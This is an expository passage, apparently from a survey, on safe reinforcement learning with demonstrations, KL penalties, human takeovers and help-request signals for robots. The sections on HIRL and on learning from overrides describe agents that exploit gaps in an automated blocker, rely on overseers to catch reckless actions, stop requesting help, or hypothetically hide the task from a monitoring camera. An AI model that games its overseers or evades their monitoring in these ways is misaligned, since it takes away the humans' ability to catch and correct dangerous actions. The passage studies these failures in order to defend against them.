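Pessimistic training addresses the wrong guesses by lowering the Q-values of actions missing from the data, so that the learner prefers demonstrated ones. But it can also rate demonstrated actions too low. Suppose the demonstrated push is really worth 0.8 and pessimistic training rates it at 0.1. If the arm then tries a poor push and gets a return of 0.3, the poor push looks like an improvement, and the arm abandons the good one. Cal-QL (Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by not letting the learned values fall below the value of a reference policy, which would be 0.8 here. The experiments measured performance and regret during fine-tuning. Regret reflects a temporary collapse in performance, but it doesn't distinguish a slow episode from one in which the arm breaks a glass.

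Jump-Start RL (Uchendu and colleagues, 2022) lets an existing policy control the first part of each episode and the learner control the rest. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier. This reduces aimless exploration, but the published experiments measured success rates and the amount of experience needed, not incidents. With the glass, the mark is near the edge, so the untrained learner would take control where a mistake is most dangerous.

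Engineers can also freeze the demonstrated policy and train a second network that adds a small correction to each action. Silver and colleagues called this residual policy learning in 2018, and again measured task success and learning speed. Freezing the policy prevents forgetting, and limiting the correction limits how far each action can deviate from the original. The deviations can still add up. If each correction moves the glass by at most 1 mm, 30 corrections in the same direction can move it from 3 cm inside the edge to the edge.

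Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, counted dangerous situations, but only after training. Their simulated robot had to drive through a hospital among moving people. They filled the replay buffer with runs by a conventional route planner and penalized the robot for departing from the planner's recommended action. They called a situation critical if the robot came within 30 cm of an obstacle. The rate of critical situations was 20.4% for plain reinforcement learning, 11.4% for reinforcement learning with the planner's runs and the penalty, and 4.8% for the planner alone.

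The ties therefore roughly halved the danger, but the learned policy still appeared less safe than the planner it imitated. Goldsztejn and Brafman then added a supervisor that switches to a slow, simple controller near obstacles, switching farther away when the robot is moving faster. This lowered the rate to 3.5%. Each figure comes from only about 40 episodes, and the uncertainty ranges of the planner and the supervised policy overlap, so the supervised policy may not be safer than the planner. In nine trials of each on a physical robot, people intervened an average of 0.2 times with the supervised policy and 1.3 times with the planner. Those trials tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

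Yang and colleagues measured safety during training as well. Their method, SaGui, uses a *guide* that has learned in a simulator to explore widely without touching hazards. A *student* then learns the actual task. It is penalized for differing from the guide, and the penalty grows when it behaves unsafely. The student controls the robot at the start of each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

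On three simulated navigation tasks, SaGui kept the average cost per episode within the limit throughout training. The only other method that did so had a guide already trained on the actual task. SaGui needed to share control between the student and the guide. The student broke the limit early in training if it was always in control. When the guide always had control, the data were safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and optimal.

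The limit allows some unsafe steps in each episode, and the guide takes over only after one occurs. That is acceptable when the robot brushes against a vase, but it cannot prevent a catastrophe on the first unsafe step. Yang and colleagues also do not count the unsafe steps the guide took while training in the simulator, and they assume that the simulator reproduces the real hazards.

### The cost of leaving the reference policy

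SaGui's penalty is an example of a common way to stay close to a demonstrated policy. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much a policy $\pi$ differs from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, here the cloned one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The learner then maximises reward minus a penalty:

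$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R(a)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. In a task with many steps, the penalty applies at every step.

Suppose the cloned policy assigns a probability of 0.001 to a push towards the edge. A policy that always makes this push has a divergence from the cloned policy of $\log(1/0.001)$, or about 6.9 nats. It scores better than the cloned policy if it raises the average reward by more than $6.9\beta$. With a reward of 1 for success and $\beta = 0.1$, the push must raise the chance of success by at least 69 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.01$, 7 points are enough.

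The best policy under this objective changes gradually instead of switching at that point. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, it multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a) \exp\left(\frac{R(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, obtain the same formula by treating the reference policy as a prior belief that the reward updates. If all other pushes earn the same and the rare push earns $3\beta$ more, the best policy makes the rare push about 2% of the time. That is 20 times as often as the reference policy does, even though the gain is well below the break-even point. The share rises to half at $6.9\beta$ and 96% at $10\beta$.

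The penalty is 6.9 nats whether the push is dangerous or merely unusual. If the reward correctly reflects the danger, the dangerous push gains nothing and the penalty hardly matters. The penalty has to prevent the push when the reward leaves something out, for example when it includes the position of the glass but not whether acid splashes out. Safety then depends on the reference policy giving the harmful action a low enough probability. Only an action with a reference probability of exactly zero is ruled out whatever its reward, because its penalty is infinite.

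### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show that the reference probabilities can be badly wrong in states the demonstrations don't cover. For continuous actions, the cloned policy often outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In their experiments, $\sigma_0$ shrank towards zero in unfamiliar states, where it should ideally grow, because training only fits the network to the recorded states.

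This matters because the KL divergence from a reference policy of this kind is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the learner's own distribution. Suppose the learner's mean push differs from the reference by 1 cm and the two standard deviations are equal. If they are 1 cm, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If they are 1 mm, it is 50 nats. When the glass is at the edge and no demonstration went there, the cloned policy may be almost certain about a bad push. The penalty then discourages the arm from backing away. A term meant to keep the arm safe can make the dangerous action the cheapest one.

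Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy with 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. Lowering the variance made the penalties larger and training unstable. At very low variance, performance collapsed or hardly improved, and still lower values caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy replaces the neural network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the action from the similarity between a new state and the recorded ones. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the recordings. They tested it on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations. With the same mean predictions, the success rate was nearly 100% using the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates and at most 20% using those from neural networks. Neither combining several networks nor setting a minimum variance solved the problem. The Gaussian process requires more computation.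 On a simulated running task with 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

These experiments measured returns and success rates, not incidents, and the remedy has a safety drawback. The penalty is weak where uncertainty is high, so the learner explores most freely where the demonstrations give the least guidance. This speeds up learning in a simulator, but on a real table, an arm at the edge would no longer be held to a bad recommendation and would have no good one to follow. In unfamiliar states, PI-SRL instead returns control to the baseline. An engineer could combine the two methods by using the Gaussian process's uncertainty to decide when to hand control to the baseline.

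### Close to the imitator but far from the expert

Even with better uncertainty estimates, the cloned policy would still differ from the person it copies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learner can do things the expert would never do even when a KL penalty keeps it close to an imitator of the expert.

Suppose the expert, choosing a single action, never pushes the glass over the edge, while the cloned policy does so with probability 0.001. The clone is excellent by the measure that cloning minimises, because the expert's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. If a learner always pushes the glass, its divergence from the clone is 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the expert is infinite, so a penalty based on the expert would have ruled it out.

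More demonstrations would lower the 0.001 in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that more demonstrations need not help much in new ones. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose no blue glass appears in the recordings. One program always pushes carefully, while another pushes carefully until a blue glass appears and then does whatever maximises the reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the imitator can't learn which one describes the expert from any number of recordings of clear glasses.

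If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A learner that follows the second program once a blue glass appears incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More data help only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The result matters for safety if maximising an imperfect reward leads to harm. It concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, so it doesn't by itself show that present systems fail in this way.

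In an experiment, they trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The reference policy was the model before this training. They gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy for the whole conversation, instead of penalizing divergence.

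With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than the teacher could reliably get by talking. Most of the divergence from the reference model came at the start, because once a conversation contains a few empty replies, the reference model also predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%.

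A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was closer to the model than to the people the model had learned from. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per word was lower. They conclude that engineers should look at total divergence, because the average can be low even when one change is decisive. But the silence was harmless, and the experiment did not test their claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple.

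The proposed remedy is an imitator that can ask the expert to act in its place. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives a left push 0.9 and a right push 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator pushes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.1. It asks the expert to act with the remaining probability of 0.3.

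If the set includes the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. An action the expert never takes therefore gets probability zero, so a KL limit excludes it. Cohen and colleagues show that the set keeps the correct model with high probability if the imitator is cautious enough about discarding models. The models in a more cautious imitator's set also disagree more, so it asks the expert more often.

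The requests become rarer because the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but there can still be many of them. If the probability of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the condition would hold, and the expert would answer about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The guarantee also depends on the expert being available and never demonstrating the harmful action.

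Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. But where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility for what the expert would do.

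## Human intervention during training

In states the demonstrations don't cover, a person watching the training can stop the robot arm before it makes a wrong push. Because her time is expensive, researchers also use her interventions to train a classifier that takes over the monitoring or a policy that needs less of it.

### HIRL: a classifier that learns when to block

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), applied to three Atari video games. At every step, a person sees the game's state and the action the learning program proposes. If that action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the program receives a penalty instead of its reward.

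The software records every state and proposed action, and whether the human overseer blocked the action. The researchers use these records to train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low enough that it should block every catastrophic action, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from training, it replaces the overseer.

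Mistakes in Atari games cause no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A single well-timed action can prevent each of these, so the overseer only had to notice that one was about to happen. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

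Two of the researchers oversaw slowed-down games for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the program caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, it caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

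Penalizing the program for catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. The program received a large penalty for each catastrophe, and catastrophes became rare, but their rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

Saunders and colleagues investigated the problem in Pong by counting how often the blocked program still attempted a catastrophic action. During normal training, it did so in about 1 episode in 80. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to 1 in 300, and it fell to zero when the program also always chose its most probable action. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help while learning continued. The program was forgetting what it had learned. Long after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden action still drifted between 1 in a billion and 3 in 10. A program that has stopped proposing dangerous actions may therefore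 start again, so the Blocker is kept in place permanently.

The Pong Blocker also worked for programs whose play it had not learned from. It stopped every catastrophe even for a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### A failure after 16 million frames

Road Runner was harder because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. A program that maximises its score therefore benefits from any such death the Blocker fails to recognise.

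With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames, but the death rate then rose almost to its level without oversight. The program had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't recognise the danger.

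The researchers found labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A trial that ended after 15 million frames would have made the faulty Blocker look reliable. Its average error rate mattered less than whether it had any error the program could exploit. A program that explores at random will eventually find such an error and, if it leads to high reward, learn to exploit it repeatedly. The Blocker then has to judge more of the states it gets wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the program's behaviour changes.

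### What the oversight costs

The person's time is the product of three quantities:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the human needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations she has to view for each catastrophic one. In Pong, she needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, and she had to view 166 observations for each one. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of her time.

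The human's work took this little time only because the untrained program kept trying the forbidden action. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. The classifier only had to learn where the bottom of the screen is. Even so, if the researchers had started with a program that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

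This creates a conflict between the two safety measures. Saunders and colleagues expect demonstrations to be useful alongside HIRL because they give the program a safer start. However, a policy cloned from a careful demonstrator rarely attempts anything dangerous. This makes the arm safer to watch, but it also makes the overseer's job harder to automate, because the overseer waits a long time for each example of a dangerous action.

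Dangers that appear late in training also require more of the human overseer's time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about two and a half years to view every frame.

Engineers can lower $\rho$ by deliberately looking for catastrophes, for example in a simulator or by staging them, as in Recovery RL. Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the person rest while the program is far from danger, as long as something reliable calls her back when she is needed.

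### Takeovers as training data

After a person blocks an action, HIRL records the block and returns control to the program. In expert guided policy optimisation (EGPO), the overseer keeps control until the danger has passed, and the policy learns from the overseer's actions during that time. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) developed EGPO in a driving simulator. Their overseer, the *guardian*, is a driving policy they had trained beforehand, so the experiments didn't need a human overseer.

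The guardian checks how likely the expert policy would be to take each action the learner proposes. If that probability is at least $\eta$, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the expert acts. Suppose an arm has four possible pushes, and the expert makes an unsafe push with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. If $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the guardian blocks every unsafe push the learner proposes, so the only remaining risk comes from the expert's own mistakes.

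Steering is continuous, and there the guarantee is weaker because $\eta$ applies to a probability density. Peng and colleagues bound the expected number of failures, with later ones discounted, by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right)$$

where $K_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $K_\eta = 1$, the bound is about 0.10. For the expert driving alone it would be 0.001. A stricter guardian, with a higher $\eta$, lowers the bound but takes over more often.

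In states where the guardian took over, training raises the Q-values of the guardian's actions and lowers those of the learner's actions. This applies the previous section's pessimistic training to demonstrations that arrive during learning. Peng and colleagues report that the method had fewer safety problems than those they compared it with, both in training and in later tests.

Two later methods replace the guardian with a person and use no reward from the environment. HACO, which Li, Peng and Zhou published in 2022, also raises the value of the person's actions above that of the policy's actions. It penalizes the policy when a takeover begins, and does so more heavily if the policy's action differed greatly from hers. PVP (proxy value propagation), which Peng, Mo and colleagues published in 2023, gives her action a value of 1 and the one she overrode a value of −1. If the arm proposes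 a push to the right, towards the edge, and she pushes left, the left push gets a value of 1 and the right push −1. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward of zero then passes these values back to earlier states, so the policy also learns about pushes that lead to this situation.

An advantage of both methods is that they use no reward function, so there is none to misspecify. But this makes the person's judgement the only standard. If she takes over needlessly or steers badly, training includes no independent measure of the results that could correct for her mistake.

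*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which keeps a reward for finishing the task and uses human takeovers on real robots. Training begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises success. While the robot practises, an operator can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that steers the arm when pushed or twisted.

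Like RLPD, on which it builds, the system draws half of each training batch from a store of demonstrations and half from a store of new experience. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), it puts the operator's corrections in both stores, which gives them a lot of weight. If the demonstration store holds 25 episodes and the other holds 500 of the same length, the learner samples each step in the demonstration store 20 times as often as each step in the other.

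The robots learned tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and flipping an object in a pan within 1 to 2.5 hours, with near-perfect success. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that imitated the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. These figures do not measure how often incidents occurred. In tasks involving contact, a low-level controller provided protection as well as the operator. It limited how far any command could move the arm from its current position, so random exploratory actions did less harm.

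### Late, inconsistent and clumsy corrections

A policy that learns from takeovers also learns from the operator's mistakes. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of mistake, inconsistent timing. They showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at various tasks, each video five times, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds).

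Delayed reactions matter because several methods penalise the last action before a takeover. If a robot arm makes a bad push and the operator reacts three pushes later, the penalty falls on a push that may have been harmless. Q-learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier actions, but discounting shrinks it. With GAINS's discount factor of 0.97 and one action per frame, a penalty that arrives 100 frames late reaches the responsible action with about 5% of its weight. The operator may react immediately the next time, and the same action then receives a much larger penalty.

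GAINS therefore estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average. The robot considers several actions and chooses the one with the best average over the lower part of its range. Suppose one push returns 10 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, and another always returns 7. The first has the higher overall average, 7.8, but it averages only 5.6 over the worst half of cases, so the robot chooses the second.

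On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, compared with about 50% for RLIF, an earlier method that learns from when people intervene, and 27% for HIL-SERL. The final GAINS policy committed no safety violations, defined as leaving the workspace, moving too fast or colliding with itself. Removing the cautious choice of actions added an average of 28 violations during training. Each result averages three training runs. In these simulations, people decided when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrective movements, so the comparison tests how well the methods tolerate badly timed interventions, but not poor corrective movements.

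Clumsy steering is the main problem for humanoid robots, which are much harder to control remotely than a single arm. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses the robot when a failure seems close. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then matches the robot's posture as closely as she can with her body and hands, and takes control. Even skilled operators go through an *adaptation* phase in which they hesitate or pull the hand back before making progress. This delay is acceptable when the robot is holding a slice of bread, but too long for catching a falling glass.

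A policy that imitated these interventions did worse on both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. ROVE separates the hesitation from the recovery by putting the penalty for a failed attempt at the end of the adaptation phase. Each step has a reward of −1, and the penalty subtracts another 500. If the operator spends 100 steps adapting and 200 finishing the task, the first adaptation step has a value of about −800. If the penalty came at the moment of takeover instead, that step would have a value of about −300, and the hesitation would look like part of a good recovery.

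ROVE also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones when it estimates the value of a state, so that one operator's fumbling does not make the estimate too low. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. GAINS has the opposite bias because its purpose is to choose what the robot does next. ROVE's optimism could be dangerous there, since it may overrate a state from which operators recover only occasionally.

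A correction can also be precise in one respect and arbitrary in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, studied corrections to the seven joints of a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the corrections was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. Their method, BEE, trains a model to predict the corrected action $\hat{a}$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ in each of the $D$ dimensions of the action. It then limits how far the policy's action $a$ may depart from the prediction:

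$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\le\epsilon$$

If the spread in one joint is three times that in another, the same departure counts nine times as much in the more consistent joint. The policy therefore follows the operator closely where she is consistent and looks for improvements elsewhere. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the estimated spread is less reliable where corrections are rare. An estimate that is too small would keep the policy close to a poor correction, much as an overconfident cloned policy does.

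### How intervention rates change

BEE starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhao and colleagues compared it with RLT, an earlier method that trains the policy directly on the operator's corrections. Both used the same amount of robot data. The intervention figures below are the share of control steps during training in which the operator controlled the robot.

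| Task | Success before training | RLT: success | RLT: steps under human control | BEE: success | BEE: steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a phone | 90% | 58% | 22.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hanging a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 62.1% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 85.3% | 90% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 26.2% | 90% | 27.4% |

On the three real tasks, BEE needed less human control and succeeded more often. Better use of each correction can therefore reduce the operator's work, but the amount of work left varies greatly. In the cloth task, the operator still controlled the robot for almost two-thirds of the steps. RLT's result on the phone task shows that training with a person in the loop can make a good policy worse, at least at first. With about three times as much data, the policy reached 97%.

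These figures average over all of training. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) tracked interventions over time on eight real tasks, including inserting a flower into a bottle and potting a pool ball. They also started from a vision-language-action model, which they first trained on demonstrations until it succeeded in at least about 40% of attempts. Operators intervened most at the beginning, and their interventions fell to zero as the policy learned. After an average of 19 minutes of robot experience, the policy succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task. With only 30 attempts per task, the true failure rate on any one task could still be up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

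The starting policy seems to have mattered a lot. Dong and colleagues tested HIL-SERL, which uses demonstrations but no large pretrained model, on four tasks, with more varied starting positions than in its original tests. It averaged 5.5 successes out of 30. With extra training, it improved from 0 to 27 successes at picking up a cube and from 1 to 13 at pool. Imitating the operator's corrections without any reward averaged 22 successes over all eight tasks, only slightly more than the starting policy's 20.5, and at pool it reduced successes from 23 to 14.

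In GAINS's simulated tasks, too, the share of steps under human control fell steadily for every method compared. A falling intervention rate may mean that the policy is becoming safer, but the rate would also fall if the operator became less attentive or the policy's mistakes became harder to see. Distinguishing these cases requires counting incidents as well as interventions. GAINS counts incidents in simulation, while the main results of BEE and EXPO-FT cover only success and intervention.

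### What the policy learns from an override

How engineers record an override affects what the policy does later. Suppose that in a state near the edge of the table, a careful push by the arm succeeds 80% of the time. A reckless push makes the person take over, and she then gets the glass to the mark 98% of the time.

Suppose the software credits the final result to the push that the arm proposed and charges nothing for the takeover. The reckless push is then worth 0.98 and the careful one 0.8, so the arm learns to push the glass towards the edge because someone always catches it. Peng and colleagues warn that a learner in EGPO tends to do this if nothing limits interventions. It earns a high reward under supervision and cannot complete the task alone. (Recovery RL also credits results to the proposed action, but its recovery policy only moves away from danger and doesn't finish the task,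 so there is less to gain from triggering it.)

EGPO prevents this dependence by limiting how much of each episode the guardian may control:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t i_t\right]\le L$$

where $i_t$ is 1 when the guardian acts and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the limit. In practice, the software subtracts a charge $\lambda$ for each step the guardian controls. It raises the charge when interventions exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. If a takeover lasts one step, the reckless push is worth $0.98-\lambda$, and any charge above 0.18 makes the careful push better. A simple version of this adjustment kept overshooting, so Peng and colleagues added terms that respond to the trend and to the accumulated error.

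A penalty for each takeover rewards every way of avoiding takeovers, not only safe behaviour. HIRL penalised the Road Runner program for each blocked action, and the program found a way to die that the Blocker did not block. If a human overseer watches through a camera, the robot arm could reduce takeovers by keeping its gripper between the camera and the glass. Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, if pushes that hide the glass happen to receive fewer penalties.

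A policy can also avoid takeovers by doing very little. The original version of RLIF penalises the policy when a person intervenes but gives no reward for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on opening a simulated cabinet. For the first 3,000 steps, it performed about as well as a version that also had a success reward and a safety penalty, but then it deteriorated rapidly. They explain that the policy was mainly learning to avoid interventions and had nothing to direct it towards the goal.

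If the policy itself requests handovers, penalizing requests can teach it not to make one when it should. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 for a request and 1 for a broken glass, and the arm's next push has a 2% chance of breaking the glass. The expected penalty for pushing without a request is 0.02, so the arm doesn't make one, and a hundred such pushes break two glasses on average. This is the right choice only if the penalties reflect the real consequences. If the glass contains acid and breaking it should carry a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for not making a request is 0.2, and the arm should have made one.

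The arm can learn to stop asking for help even when the penalties are set correctly. It receives a penalty for every request, but a fall happens only about once in 50 unassisted pushes. Early in training, it may have received several request penalties before any fall happens. A very good overseer makes this worse, because if she prevents every fall, the training data contain the penalties for requests but no falls to show their benefit. But if requests carry no penalty, the arm gains from asking whenever the person is even slightly better at the task, and it has no incentive to become independent.

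Engineers can also make overrides invisible to the learner by recording only the action the robot carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses how common learning algorithms respond when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes, while others try to avoid changes that lower their reward.

Q-learning ignores human takeovers. It updates the value of the push that happened, and the glass moves the same way whoever chose that push. It also estimates future value by assuming that the arm will be free to take its best action at the next step. Takeovers therefore do not change the value of a push, and the arm has no reason to provoke them or to hide from the overseer. An algorithm that compares whole policies by the total reward they earn under supervision does give the arm such a reason, because takeovers affect that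 total.

Invisibility also has a drawback. If the person blocks a dangerous push every time, the arm never observes the result and so never corrects the push's Q-value. If that value started too high, it can stay too high, and the arm may keep proposing the push throughout training. A human or Blocker overseer then has to be there to block it each time.

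## Detecting the states in which to ask

If the arm keeps attempting the same dangerous push, the overseer has to watch every time to block it, unless the arm can ask her for help first. To do so, the arm needs a *signal*, a number that it can compute in any state and that tends to be high when it needs help. It requests a handover when the signal exceeds a threshold. Clouse's 1996 rule, under which the agent asked for help when its Q-values were close together, used an early signal of this kind. Later signals draw on demonstrations, several copies of the policy, or records of past failures, and the dangers a signal misses depend largely on the data used to build it.

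### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from a practical problem with DAgger. The expert has to label every state the policy visits, and human drivers label poorly when the car doesn't respond to their steering. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that looks at the camera image and predicts whether the policy $\pi$ is about to differ from the expert $\pi^*$ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

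$$\|\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 > \tau$$

If the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives. Otherwise the policy drives.

The training data are states with a recorded expert action. The software runs the policy on each state, compares the policy's action with the expert's and labels the state as safe or unsafe. Some of these states come from a separate set of recordings, because a policy agrees with the expert more closely on the examples it learned from than on new ones. In later rounds, the expert labels only the states that the second network flags, and both networks then learn from the enlarged data.

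In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and drove more laps without a crash. The expert was a program that could read the simulator's internal state. Zhang and Cho suggest that predicting trouble is easier than driving. A network may learn that crowded roads are difficult without learning how to drive on them.

The method needs no examples of failure, but it can detect only the differences between the policy and the expert that it measures. In these experiments, it measured differences in steering but not in braking. If a stopped car blocks the lane and the expert would brake without turning the wheel, a policy that drives straight into the car has a measured difference of zero.

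The size of the difference between the agent's action and the expert's is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. If the arm pushes a glass 1 cm further than the expert would, the mistake is harmless in the middle of the table, but the glass falls if it was 5 mm from the edge. A threshold low enough to catch the mistake near the edge would cause needless requests everywhere else.

SafeDAgger also tends to switch back and forth between the person and the policy. The policy takes over again as soon as the predicted difference falls below $\tau$, and it may need help again a few steps later. LazyDAgger, a variant, reduces this switching by making interventions longer. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, explains that the person keeps control until the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the person is in control, the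 software can compare their actions directly with the policy's instead of relying on a prediction.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports that this reduced switches by an average of 60% compared with SafeDAgger on three simulated tasks. Switches also fell by 60% when a physical robot handled fabric, and the resulting policy had a 60% higher success rate.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

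Ideally, the robot would be allowed to differ less from the expert near danger, but it doesn't know where the danger is. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore uses a state's unfamiliarity as a proxy for its closeness to danger. An expert normally keeps some distance from dangerous states, so a state unlike those in her recordings is more likely to be near danger.

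To measure unfamiliarity, they train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task separately. In states that the recordings cover, the networks have all learned similar actions. Elsewhere, nothing makes them agree. The signal is the variance of their proposed actions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ around the mean $\bar{a}$:

$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(a_k(s) - \bar{a}(s)\bigr)^2$$

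If five networks propose pushes of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, the variance is 0.004. If they propose 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, it is 2.

EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if this variance is low and the mean action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action, so the expert has to supply one whenever the variance is low. A program can do this easily, but a system that decides by itself when to call a person can use only the variance.

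Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum. Its state is only an angle and a speed, so they could map where each condition let the policy act. They adjusted the thresholds so that both conditions permitted the same share of states. The variance condition permitted states close to the recorded ones, while the difference condition also permitted scattered regions where the policy and the expert agreed by chance.

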